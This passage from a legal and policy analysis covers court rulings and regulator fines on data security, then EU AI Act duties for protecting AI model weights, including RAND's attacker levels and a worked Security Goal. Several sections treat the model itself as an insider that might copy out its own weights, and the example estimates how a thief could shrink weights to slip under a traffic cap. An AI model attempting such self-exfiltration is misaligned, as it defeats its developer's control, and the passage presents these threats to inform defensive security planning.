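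The court applied the Bulgarian ruling and required the contractor to prove that its security had been appropriate. It considered transport encryption insufficient when a falsified invoice could cost a customer so much. It described end-to-end encryption as the current method of choice and said that a business unwilling to use it could send its invoices by post.

The higher regional court in Karlsruhe had reached the opposite result in July 2023. A company had bought a used car from another company for €13,500 and paid the price into a fraudster's account after receiving a falsified invoice. The court ordered the buyer to pay the seller. It held that the GDPR did not apply to information about companies, so no statute set a level of security for the email. The court instead required the security that businesses could legitimately expect of each other and that was reasonable to provide, which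 did not include end-to-end encryption.

These two judgments applied different standards, so they conflict less than their results suggest. An expectation among businesses depends on common practice, much like the generally accepted rules of technology. But under Article 32, the contractor in Schleswig-Holstein could not rely on common practice as a defence.

A December 2020 decision of the administrative court in Mainz is harder to reconcile with the Schleswig-Holstein ruling. The state's data protection authority had reprimanded a lawyer for sending client information by email without end-to-end encryption. The court applied the GDPR and annulled the reprimand. It considered transport encryption generally sufficient, even for lawyers, unless there were signs of a special risk. Treating the large invoice in the Schleswig-Holstein case as such a risk does not fully explain the difference,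 because a client's secrets can be worth more than €15,000. The four years between the rulings do not fully explain it either, because end-to-end encryption for email was already decades old in 2020.

The Schleswig-Holstein ruling also has weaknesses. Encryption mainly keeps a message secret, but the customer lost her money because somebody altered an invoice. A digital signature, which reveals any change to a document, addresses that attack more directly, and many end-to-end systems include one. Neither would help much if the criminals had taken over the contractor's computer and could send invoices in its name. The ruling is also hard to apply if the customer has no software for receiving encrypted mail, because a measure that needs the recipient's cooperation is not fully available to the sender. Sending the invoice by post or letting customers download it from a secure website would solve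 this problem.

No German court outside Schleswig-Holstein has to follow the ruling. But a business that emails large invoices to private customers can no longer safely assume that transport encryption is enough. A cheap precaution is to name the payment account in the original contract and state there that the business will never change it by email.

### Judging the past without hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who did not know the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who were told that a flood had occurred considered the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to counter the effect made no significant difference.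 The rule that a breach does not by itself prove inadequate security is only a partial safeguard, because a judge may accept it and still overestimate the risk that the controller should have seen.

Insisting on dates is a more practical protection. Suppose that in June 2019 a thief copied the database of the company that stored its passwords with 10,000 iterations. A claimant may rely on Django's default of 100,000, set in December 2017, but not on OWASP's recommendation of 310,000, made in 2021. She can still use a document from 2021 to prove what people already knew in 2019, such as the speed of the graphics cards then on sale.

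If an authority were considering a fine for the whole period, however, and the company still used 10,000 iterations in 2022, OWASP's figure would count against the company for the later part, for the same reason that the Virgin Mobile infringement outlasted the breach. A court hearing a damages claim looks for a failing that made the theft possible, while an authority considering a fine can look at every month in which the measures were too weak.

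Improvements made after a breach also need careful interpretation as evidence. UODO pointed out that Morele.net had introduced several monitoring tools only after the leak, and concluded that with these tools the company could have detected the intruder and taken steps to prevent the theft. The speed of the change suggests that the tools were available and affordable, but it does not show that the company was unreasonable to lack them earlier, because a breach also gives a company new information about its risks. If courts treated every improvement as an admission, companies would have a reason to delay repairs until litigation ended. UODO needed other evidence that a retailer with over two million customers should have monitored its network in 2018, and the missing risk analysis provided some.

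Because the controller bears the burden of proof in a damages claim, it often wins or loses on its own records. The most useful document is a risk assessment from before the attack that covers the route the attacker took, even if it concluded that the risk was acceptable. The controller should also have a dated record of how it compared the available measures. It also needs proof that the chosen measures were working, such as test results, system logs and access records, because the Court of Justice of the EU told national courts to examine the measures' practical effects. A company whose logs show exactly what an intruder copied can also contest claims from people whose data was not copied, whereas Morele.net did not know for certain what it had lost.

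Where another company handles the data, the controller's file should cover that company too. Fortum had not checked Pika's security before signing the contract and had never used its right to audit. The only evidence it could offer the authority was that Pika was a market leader and that they had worked together for years without an incident, neither of which could show how Pika would handle a new database.

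## What regulators' fines show about the level demanded

Few security failures reach a court. Regulators' fines are more common, and they show what the authorities expect in practice. In recent decisions from the UK and France, the authorities mostly fined companies for lacking measures that official bodies had recommended for years. They seldom asked whether a company had the best protection on the market.

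Official guidance may recommend a measure that is not in common use. A regulator can easily prove that guidance recommended something in 2018, because the guidance is dated. It is much harder to prove how many companies had followed it, and regulators rarely try.

The table covers eight fines in six cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, imposed the first five, and the CNIL, its French counterpart, imposed the others. The ICO relied heavily on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and in one case on that of Citrix, a maker of remote access software. The table compares the French cases with a 2021 guide to multi-factor authentication by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The last column shows how old the guidance was when the breach happened, a rough proxy for how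 long the measure had been common.

| Company | Fine | Date | What was missing | Guidance | Age at the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | £3,076,320 | 26 March 2025 | Second login factor for remote access, regular scans for known flaws, reliable patching | Citrix, 2016; NCSC, 2018 | 4 to 6 years |
| 23andMe | £2,310,000 | 5 June 2025 | Compulsory second login factor, proper checks for stolen passwords | NCSC, 2018 | 5 years |
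| Capita plc and Capita Pension Solutions | £8 million and £6 million | 15 October 2025 | Separate tiers of administrator account, quick response to alerts | NCSC, 2018 | 5 years |
| LastPass | £1,228,283 | 20 November 2025 | Company-managed devices for staff with critical keys | ICO, 2014; NCSC, 2021 | 1 to 8 years |
| Free Mobile and Free | €27 million and €15 million | January 2026 | Robust login for staff working remotely, effective detection of unusual activity | ANSSI, 2021 (comparison) | 3 years |
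| France Travail | €5 million | 22 January 2026 | Adequate protection of advisers' accounts | ANSSI, 2021 (comparison) | 2 years |

The amounts are a poor guide to how bad each company's security was, because they depend partly on turnover and some cover other failings. Free Mobile's fine was also for telling customers too little about the breach and for keeping old data too long. Mondaq's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR* reports that the company still held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier.

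### Advanced

Advanced supplies software to the NHS, Britain's health service, and to care providers. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against the company, an attacker logged in through Citrix on 2 August 2022 with a valid username and password. Nobody has established how the attacker obtained the password. Advanced did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, on that system.

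Five and a half hours later, the attacker probably ran a file that exploited Zerologon, a flaw in Windows that can give an intruder administrator control of a whole network. Microsoft had released a patch almost two years earlier, and the flaw had the highest possible severity score. The attacker switched off antivirus software, copied about 19 gigabytes of data and launched ransomware. The stolen data concerned 79,404 people and included details of how to get into the homes of 890 of them. Advanced took systems offline to contain the attack, and some customers could not use their software for 284 days.

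For each failing, the ICO discussed the state of the art under a separate heading. For the missing second factor, it cited the Citrix and NCSC advice and its own guidance on passwords, and called the measure a "widely utilised industry standard security solution". For patching, it cited Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme that requires companies to install critical updates within 14 days. In the German scheme, most of this would be evidence of the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest of the three levels. The ICO may still think "state of the art" requires more. A company that fails the lower test also fails the higher one, so the ICO had no reason to apply the higher one.

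Advanced could not use cost as a defence, because it already owned a tool that scans for known flaws and used it on its corporate network, though not on the health systems. It had also tested a working second login factor in spring 2021, but held it back because it planned to replace the old products and believed customers would object. Some users, such as part-time cleaners, had no company device on which to receive a code. The ICO considered this argument and still found an infringement.

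Two applications holding about 95% of the personal data in that part of the business had a second authentication factor. The attacker came in through the other 5% and could then reach everything. So a company that measures its protection by the share of data covered can badly misjudge its risk.

Advanced might have patched the server in time, but it could not prove this because it had no accurate record of its patching and its repairs after the attack had overwritten the evidence. The ICO counted the lack of evidence against the company.

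The ICO had already fined British Airways £20 million in October 2020 over a 2018 attack that also began with a Citrix login without a second factor. That fine came almost two years before the attack on Advanced, so the company had time to learn from the case.

### 23andMe

23andMe, a genetic testing company, did offer its customers a second factor. The ICO decided that offering it was not enough.

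The attacker used credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one website on many others in case people have reused them. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against the company, the attack lasted at least five months in 2023 and exposed the data of 155,592 customers in the UK. The company had offered a second factor since 2019, but only 0.2% of its customers worldwide had switched it on. Another 21.5% logged in through Google or Apple. The attacker did not get into any of those accounts.

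23andMe said it had left the second login factor optional because its customers tended to be older and it wanted them to be able to log in easily. The ICO found no sign that the company had surveyed them or run a trial before deciding this. It also thought making the second factor compulsory would have cost little more, since the company had already built it.

Of these cases, the 23andMe case comes closest to a regulator declaring an accepted measure inadequate. In 2023 many consumer websites still let people log in with only an email address and a password, and that summer an optional second factor was normal in the industry. Two competitors, Ancestry and MyHeritage, announced compulsory second factors only after the attack on 23andMe became public.

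In its 2018 advice, the NCSC called a second factor one of the most effective additions to a password and said it was "best used where there may be additional risk", for example when someone logs in from a new device. The advice did not clearly demand a second factor for every customer, but the ICO turned it into a duty to require one, because the accounts gave access to genetic data, which nobody can change after a leak.

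The ICO compared 23andMe's password checks with a better measure that was available, as a strict reading of "state of the art" would require. 23andMe checked new passwords against a list of 20,000 stolen ones, although a free service offered a list of more than 500 million. The ICO also thought the company should have let customers choose an unpredictable username instead of using their email address, but conceded that the law does not explicitly require this and that it would not reliably stop an attack.

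However, the ICO did not insist on the strongest protection. 23andMe has required a second factor since November 2023, but customers can use a code sent by email, which doesn't protect them if the thief controls their email account. Physical security keys are much stronger. The ICO still treated the infringement as having ended on 31 December 2024, when the company had made its other improvements. The level required in this case was above common practice but below the best available.

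After the attack, the company also began requiring customers to enter their date of birth before downloading their raw genetic data. The ICO remarked that an attacker can often find a date of birth in public records or earlier leaks, and that the US standards institute NIST no longer accepts such questions. The check is near the end of its life cycle, since experts no longer recognise it even though every customer still knows it. The ICO's finding, however, was that the company had no extra check before the attack.

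The ICO dated the infringement from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, so its decision doesn't establish whether a password alone had once been enough for the company's login, or when it stopped being enough.

Spain's data protection authority later fined 23andMe €2.4 million over the same breach. The authority found similar failings, according to Slaughter and May's *The 23andMe cyber saga continues at a global scale*. It is mildly reassuring that the two authorities agreed, although both already knew how the attacker had got in when they judged the company's security.

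### Higher demands on some companies

The cases against Capita and LastPass show what can lead a regulator to demand stronger security. Capita is a large outsourcing company that runs pension schemes, among other services. In March 2023 an attacker got into one device on its network and, about four and a half hours later, into an administrator account with very wide powers. The attacker took data on more than 6.6 million people.

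In the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against Capita, the main missing measure was tiering, which means giving administrators separate accounts for ordinary machines and for the central servers, so that a thief who steals an account for the ordinary machines cannot use it to control the servers. The NCSC had recommended tiering in February 2018. The ICO accepted that introducing it on a network like Capita's would be complex and potentially costly, but it expected a company with Capita's "size and resources" to go further than a smaller one. The ICO evidently considers the company's means as well as the cost of the measure, at least when those means are large, although on a strictly objective reading of Article 32 only the cost should count.

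When it considered the "state of the art", the ICO observed that many solutions to this problem were available and that Capita had used none of them. The test was whether Capita had adequately addressed a known problem. The ICO did not rank the solutions or say which one Capita should have bought, and it would have accepted an equivalent.

Capita knew about the weakness because simulated attacks on parts of its network had revealed it in August 2022 and again in January and February 2023. It also missed its own targets, taking 58 hours to act on a high-risk alert that it should have dealt with in 60 minutes (Figueiredo, 2025, *Capita's privacy fine appropriate for 'egregious' failings, UK watchdog says*). A regulator with evidence like this hardly needs to argue about the state of the art.

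LastPass makes a password manager, a program that stores customers' passwords in an encrypted vault. One of its senior engineers could open a work vault containing critical company keys from a personal computer that also had a video streaming program with a known flaw. An attacker used the flaw to record the engineer's master password and eventually reached a backup database with details of 1.6 million UK customers.

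The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against LastPass contains the strictest wording in these cases. The ICO found that, given its business and resources, LastPass should have had stringent procedures to protect customers' data "to the greatest extent possible". Older guidance was milder. In 2014 the ICO had advised companies to separate work data from private data and limit the choice of devices, without banning personal devices. In 2021 the NCSC warned that opening company data in a browser on a personal device was risky, and advised companies that allowed it to make sure staff understood why. Of the older guidance, only the NCSC's framework for assessing essential services, in a version from April 2022, clearly treated administrators' use of unmanaged devices as a failure.

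The ICO derived from these sources a firm rule that staff with access to the most sensitive keys should have used only devices the company managed. It admitted that this would not have removed the risk, since an earlier stage of the attack had involved a company laptop. The rule is sensible for a business that looks after other people's passwords, but the guidance did not state it outright.

Even so, the ICO did not penalise every measure that fell short of published advice. LastPass protected its customers' master passwords with 100,100 iterations of PBKDF2 by default, when OWASP was recommending 310,000. The setting mattered because the attacker had copied the encrypted vaults of more than 1.2 million people in the UK. The ICO described the setting in the notice but based its findings only on the use of personal devices and on letting employees link their work and private accounts. This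 suggests that falling below a recommended figure will not automatically bring a fine, though it doesn't amount to approval, and customers could raise the number themselves.

### From guidance to fine

The NCSC published its advice on second factors in 2018, and the ICO fined Advanced and 23andMe in 2025. Investigations account for much of that gap. In these six cases, the fine came between about 15 months and a little over three years after the attack or its discovery. A compliance officer reading a new decision therefore learns what the authority expected two or three years ago.

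The ICO dated Capita's infringement from 25 May 2018, less than four months after the NCSC published its advice on administrator accounts. The duty therefore applied almost immediately, although the ICO fined Capita only seven years later, after an attack had exposed the infringement.

The French cases show that a regulator may also fault companies for security failures that predate its own guidance. In October 2024 an attacker broke into the systems of the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free and reached data on 24 million contracts. According to *Data breach* (2026), the CNIL's summary of its two decisions, staff connected to the network remotely through a login that was not robust enough, and the companies' tools for spotting abnormal behaviour did not work. The CNIL called the missing protections "basic security measures". But it did not adopt its own recommendation on multi-factor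 authentication until 20 March 2025, five months after the attack, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopts data protection recommendations*.

In its review of 2025, the law firm Hogan Lovells argues that this order of events is the CNIL's method, with sanctions coming before recommendations and companies having to infer the rules. That is only partly true of security. ANSSI had published its guide to multi-factor authentication three years before the attack on Free, so companies could already find the rule outside the CNIL's website. Also, two decisions, against Google and Shein, made up 98% of the €486 million in fines that year, and they mainly concerned cookies and advertising.

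Free's parent company, Iliad, has appealed the fine to France's highest administrative court (Newman, 2026, *Iliad appeals French €42m privacy fine over 2024 cyberattack*). The judges may disagree with the regulator about which security measures counted as basic in 2024.

France Travail, the state employment agency, did not contest its fine. The CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) explains that in early 2024 hackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers who help disabled people find work. They reached data on everyone who had registered with the agency in the previous 20 years. In a statement, France Travail (2026) called the fine severe and listed what it had promised to improve, none of which is a new technology: passwords, access rights, multi-factor authentication, the amount of data each account can reach, and monitoring.

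### Cases that never lead to a fine

Almost everything known about these authorities' expectations comes from companies that suffered a serious breach and could not hide it. Advanced only processed data for others, so the law did not oblige it to tell the ICO about the attack. The ICO contacted Advanced after the media reported disruption at the NHS. The CNIL inspected Free after many complaints, which eventually exceeded 2,500. Companies with equally weak logins do not appear in the record if nobody attacked them or the intruder went unnoticed.

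This probably makes the failures look more basic than they are across the economy. Attackers prefer easy targets, so companies without two-factor authentication are more likely to suffer a breach. Regulators also have reason to choose failings they can prove, and it is easier to show that a company ignored advice from 2018 than to persuade a judge that it should have bought a new product. When a company with good security suffers a breach, the regulator may close the file, and outsiders don't learn which measures it considered good enough.

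Settlements also limit what the decisions can prove. Advanced and Capita each paid much less than the ICO had first proposed, with Capita's fine falling from £45 million to £14 million, and both agreed not to appeal. No court will therefore examine how the ICO applied the state of the art to them, whereas judges did examine the technical findings against Morele.net.

The European Data Protection Board's digest of security decisions, published in January 2024, is a useful check because it also covers cases that ended in a reprimand or no penalty. It draws on a register of cross-border cases and includes accidental disclosures as well as hacking and ransomware. A company looking for measures that an authority accepted will find more there than in a list of the largest fines. But cross-border cases also tend to start with a complaint or a reported breach, so the digest only partly corrects the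 bias that comes from looking at fines alone.

The fines are therefore good evidence of the minimum that regulators demand. A company that allows remote access without a second authentication factor in 2026 should expect a regulator to find its security inadequate. But having every measure mentioned in these decisions does not show that a company has reached the state of the art, because the authorities had little occasion to say what is required beyond the minimum.

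Inspections could produce a fairer sample. The CNIL has said that from 2026 it will check whether companies require multi-factor authentication from everyone with remote access to a database, including partners and processors. Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026) says that failing to require it may lead to enforcement proceedings. If an inspector found the gap before an attacker did, the authority would have to judge the measure without the hindsight of a breach.

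### Enforcement of NIS2

No published fine against a company for weak security under NIS2 seems comparable with these decisions yet, mainly because many of the national laws are new or were still unfinished this spring. The most visible enforcement has been against governments. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states for missing the October 2024 deadline to pass those laws, and sent 19 of them a formal warning in May 2025.

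NIS2 could eventually provide better evidence than the GDPR. Authorities may inspect "essential" entities, such as large electricity suppliers, without waiting for an incident. For "important" entities, the less critical category, they need some indication of a problem first. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher, for important ones.

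The two laws also overlap. If a data protection authority has already fined a company under the GDPR, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct. When hackers steal patients' records from a hospital, the data protection authority may therefore still be the one to judge the hospital's security. NIS2 fines are more likely to matter after attacks that stop a service without exposing personal data. The GDPR cases are little guide to how much security a power station or a water company needs against such attacks.

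## What EU law requires for the security of AI model weights

No European court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on the theft of an AI model's weights. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act covers weights most directly. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Recital 115 lists model theft among the dangers and securing the weights among the ways to prevent it, though the article doesn't mention weights.

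Point (a) of Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The point on cybersecurity, a few lines later, requires "adequate" protection instead, so legislators probably meant to set two different standards. Adequacy depends on the risk. A provider that ignores a cheap and effective defence will struggle to call its security adequate, but it doesn't breach Article 55 merely because a better defence is on the market.

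Other EU rules can also apply to model weights. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to weights only when the model is part of a high-risk system. The GDPR's security requirements, in Article 32, apply if the weights contain personal data that somebody could extract. The European Data Protection Board stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a developer cannot assume that its weights fall outside Article 32. NIS2 applies to cloud companies and data centres that store weights for others, including developers that sell these services.

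### The definitions in the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain what "adequate" means. The most detailed guide is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the EU. The chapter's glossary defines three terms that matter for security.

"Best practice" is what the providers of these models currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose. An appropriate measure may be best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

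Best practice in this sense resembles the generally accepted rules of technology in German doctrine, but a measure needs acceptance from only a small number of companies and does not need a long record. The Code's "state of the art" covers parts of both higher German levels. It includes research and, unlike the German middle level, does not require a measure to be available or fit for practical use.

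Suppose every large developer encrypts its stored weights, and two of them also use chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. Suppose also that a university group has built a prototype that would detect a thief even on those chips. In this example, encrypting stored weights is best practice, and the chips are state of the art under both the Code and the GDPR. The prototype could be state of the art under the Code, but it isn't under the GDPR because nobody can buy it.

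### Commitment 6 and its exemption

Under Commitment 6, signatories promise to adequately protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle. The protection must keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". The commitment lasts until the provider securely deletes the weights or they become publicly available for download.

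A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. A model that only equals a downloadable one is not exempt. It is unclear how to compare models with different strengths. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at nearly everything but better at designing pathogens, and stealing it could still be very dangerous. The sensible reading is that the downloadable model must be better in every capability that creates a systemic risk.

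The exemption does not depend on who made the other model downloadable. If thieves stole a leading model and put it online, every signatory with a weaker model could claim the exemption. That would be logical, since the thieves would already have done the damage, but one company's security failure could then release others from their commitment. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could still ask why an exempt model had no protection.

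### The Security Goal and RAND's levels

Measure 6.1 requires each provider to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats", insiders and any other attackers the provider should expect, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The glossary's definition of insiders includes AI models, because a model might try to copy its own weights to another computer.

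The glossary also defines the outside attacker that the provider must plan for as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

The drafters evidently took this from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. It describes five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, each of which should probably stop the corresponding attacker. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same name that it also identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and estimates how feasible each is for the different attackers.

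| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institutions, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

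The least capable outside attacker that the Code requires providers to plan for is RAND's third class, with the budget given in euros instead of dollars. A provider that plans only for this minimum therefore does not plan to stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, which has ten times the people and money of the third-class attacker and can also intercept communications and protect its agents from prosecution.

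The minimum may not be enough, because the goal must also include "other expected threat actors". A company with one of the world's most capable models could hardly argue that no government would want to steal it. But the Code does not name states or specify which of RAND's levels providers must reach. It mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance that a provider can use as a reference when describing its security.

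RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models, without revising the levels for weights. It identifies 44 ways of stealing these secrets and proposes five corresponding security levels. The secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND calls the new framework descriptive, not prescriptive, so a provider should not treat its levels as legal requirements.

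### The measures in Appendix 4

To meet its Security Goal, a provider must carry out the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code. Most of them protect "unreleased" weights, including those of models that customers can use online but cannot download.

| Part | What the measures must achieve | Some of the listed methods |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malware out of the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular patching |
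| Protection of the weights | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying | Register of all copies, alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Access through software | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights | Checks of permissions every six months, security reviews of code, limits on output |
| Insiders | Stop employees or models from stealing weights or sabotaging training | Background checks, sealed-off environments for models, checks of training data |
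| Assurance | Confirm that the protection works | Simulated attacks, independent reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |

Each item in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with a method. A provider may use a different method, for example because its systems work differently, but that method must achieve the same objective, and the provider must justify the change to the AI Office. This solves one problem with fixed rules such as the 128-bit threshold in the Massachusetts statute, because the objective of preventing unauthorised access will still apply if the Code's 256-bit figure goes out of date.

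Neither Commitment 6 nor the rule on replacing methods mentions cost. Unlike a controller under the GDPR, a signatory can therefore rely on cost only where a method applies "as appropriate", such as confidential computing, which uses special chips to protect weights while a model is running. The Code's principle of proportionality is based on the size of the risk, not the provider's budget, although small companies may have simpler ways to comply.

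Much of the appendix is ordinary security practice, and a signatory with the failings that led to the Advanced and Capita fines would fall short here too. The AI-specific measures, such as the register of copies and the sealed-off environments for models, are more demanding. The measures must also meet the Security Goal, so completing the list is not enough by itself, and a provider that expects a state to attack may have to do much more.

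### Whether the security must be state of the art

Commitment 6 requires "adequate" protection, and Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" mitigations. Neither mentions the state of the art, though other parts of the Code do. A signatory's framework for managing risk must be state of the art, as must its model evaluations, its methods of estimating risk, and its techniques for testing whether safety measures work. This suggests that a provider may protect its weights with best practice rather than the state of the art, as long as it meets its Security Goal.

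The main argument for a stricter reading rests on recital (a) of the Code, in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced measures. Nobody can conclusively rule out the theft of files that have to be loaded onto many connected machines. Read literally, the exception would therefore never apply to a provider of a dangerous model, and the provider would always need state-of-the-art security.

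The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different commitment, interprets the Code using the usual legal methods of wording, context and purpose, along with the principle of proportionality. Here, wording and context support the reading that best practice can sometimes be enough. The recital's wording is "often", not "always", and the glossary allows an appropriate measure to be best practice. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep their justifications for choosing a particular best practice, state of the art or more innovative method, which would make little sense if best practice were never enough.

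The Code's purpose supports the stricter reading, since signatories have to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes research, so a rule that always required the state of the art could push providers to rely on defences that nobody has tested in practice, which might make theft easier.

Recital (a) is best read as putting the burden of explanation on the provider. If a model could help somebody kill thousands of people and its weights have only the protection that is normal in the industry, the provider must be able to show why that is enough. If best practice would not stop an attacker named in the Security Goal, the provider has to go further. If best practice does meet a properly chosen goal, the provider is not in breach merely because better protection exists. No court has decided the point, and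 a court would start from the word "adequate" in Article 55 rather than from a recital in a voluntary code.

### When a provider has to stop

Measure 4.2 makes the consequences of poor security more serious, because signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but must define measurable levels of risk, justify them and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for someone getting around the security measures.

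If the risks are unacceptable, or are likely to become unacceptable soon, the provider has to reduce them before it proceeds. It may need to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it has to improve its safeguards and assess the risks again. The rule covers development, so a company whose weights are too easy to steal may have to pause training as well as delay the release.

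Withdrawing a model from the market does little to prevent theft, because the weights are still on the provider's servers. A provider that discovers a serious weakness has to fix it, move the weights somewhere safer or delete them. It could also end its obligations under Commitment 6 by publishing the weights, but only if it considered the risks of making the model available to everyone acceptable.

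The provider chooses the Security Goal, the criteria for acceptable risk and the evidence. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office therefore has to enforce definitions that providers partly write and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The objection applies strongly to security, because a company that names foreign intelligence services among the attackers it must keep out sets itself a much harder goal than one that names only criminals, and could be the first to fall short.

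The minimum attacker and the word "expected" limit this problem, since the AI Office can object if a provider leaves out an attacker it should obviously expect. But the choice of attackers also depends on what the model can do, and evidence about capabilities is hard to compare too. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach different conclusions about who would want to steal the models.

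### A worked example: writing and meeting a Security Goal

A hypothetical company with 600 employees is training its most capable model yet. Tests of an early version suggest that the finished model could give a small group substantial help in making a biological weapon. Every downloadable model is weaker, so the exemption does not apply. The company writes that its security is meant to protect the weights against:

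- a criminal group of ten experienced professionals who start without access and spend six months and €1 million on the attack
- any one employee or contractor, including an administrator of the servers that hold the weights
- the model itself, or any other AI system on the company's network
- from the day of release, a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, with about 100 people, a year and €10 million

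The Code specifically requires the first three. The company adds the fourth because it expects governments to want the finished model. It cannot yet stop such an operation, but Measure 6.2 allows a provider to phase in its protections as a model becomes more capable. The company has to show that the early version is not dangerous enough to need full protection. If training goes faster than planned, it has to bring forward the date for full protection or pause training.

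It then works through the ways each attacker could get the weights out. The files take up 2,000 gigabytes. The servers that run the model send customers about 20 gigabytes of answers a day, and the company caps all outgoing traffic at 25 gigabytes a day. A thief inside the network could therefore send out 5 gigabytes a day without disrupting the service, and would need 400 days to copy everything, which is longer than the six months in the goal.

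But the thief could first shrink the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, which often makes a model only slightly worse. Copying the resulting 500 gigabytes would take 100 days, so the cap is too high. The company lowers it to 22 gigabytes a day, which leaves 2 for the thief and raises the time to 250 days. The cap only limits theft over the network, and an administrator could still steal a disk, so the company also requires two people to be present whenever anybody opens a server.

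The company departs from the appendix only in how it protects encryption keys. The appendix lists a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a server. The company instead keeps its keys in separate tamper-resistant devices in a locked room and releases them only to approved servers. It writes down why this prevents unauthorised access at least as well as the chip would.

Next, the company tests the result by hiring ten specialists and giving them four months to try to get the weights. They trick an engineer into approving a login and find an old backup of the weights that is missing from the register of copies. The company deletes the backup, searches for others and hires a different team, which fails to get the weights.

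One failed test attack is weak evidence of good security, because even if real attackers would succeed half the time, a test attack would still fail half the time. Three failures in a row would be more convincing, because with the same poor security they would happen only one time in eight. The company therefore plans two more tests and supports its case in the meantime with access logs, records of how quickly staff answered alerts and an outside review of the servers. None of this proves that the company could stop an intelligence service, so it needs a separate, tougher test before release.

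If the second team had also stolen the weights, the company could not honestly have called the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 would have required it to stop until it had fixed the problem. When the company releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report containing the Security Goal, the measures, why they meet the goal, and the explanation for its key storage. If anybody later steals the weights, the company has five days from learning of the theft to send an initial incident report.

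### Who has signed, and what signing proves

Before enforcement began, the European Commission wrote on its AI Act help site that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. The list of signatories it published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers weights.

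A company that has not signed the Code of Practice is still subject to Article 55, but it may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). GovAI adds that the Commission draws on the Code when assessing those other means. A company that declined to sign in order to avoid Appendix 4 may therefore have to explain why its own measures are as good. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the same overview.

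Signing the Code proves only that a company has promised to follow it. According to the Code's list of objectives, even adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider had followed Appendix 4 and still find its security inadequate. A harmonised standard would give a provider more protection, since following one creates a presumption of compliance.

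Signing the Code has some legal value. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety and security work matched the Code. Such a description is a useful starting point for an inspector, who would still need to see the tests and logs behind it.

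### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

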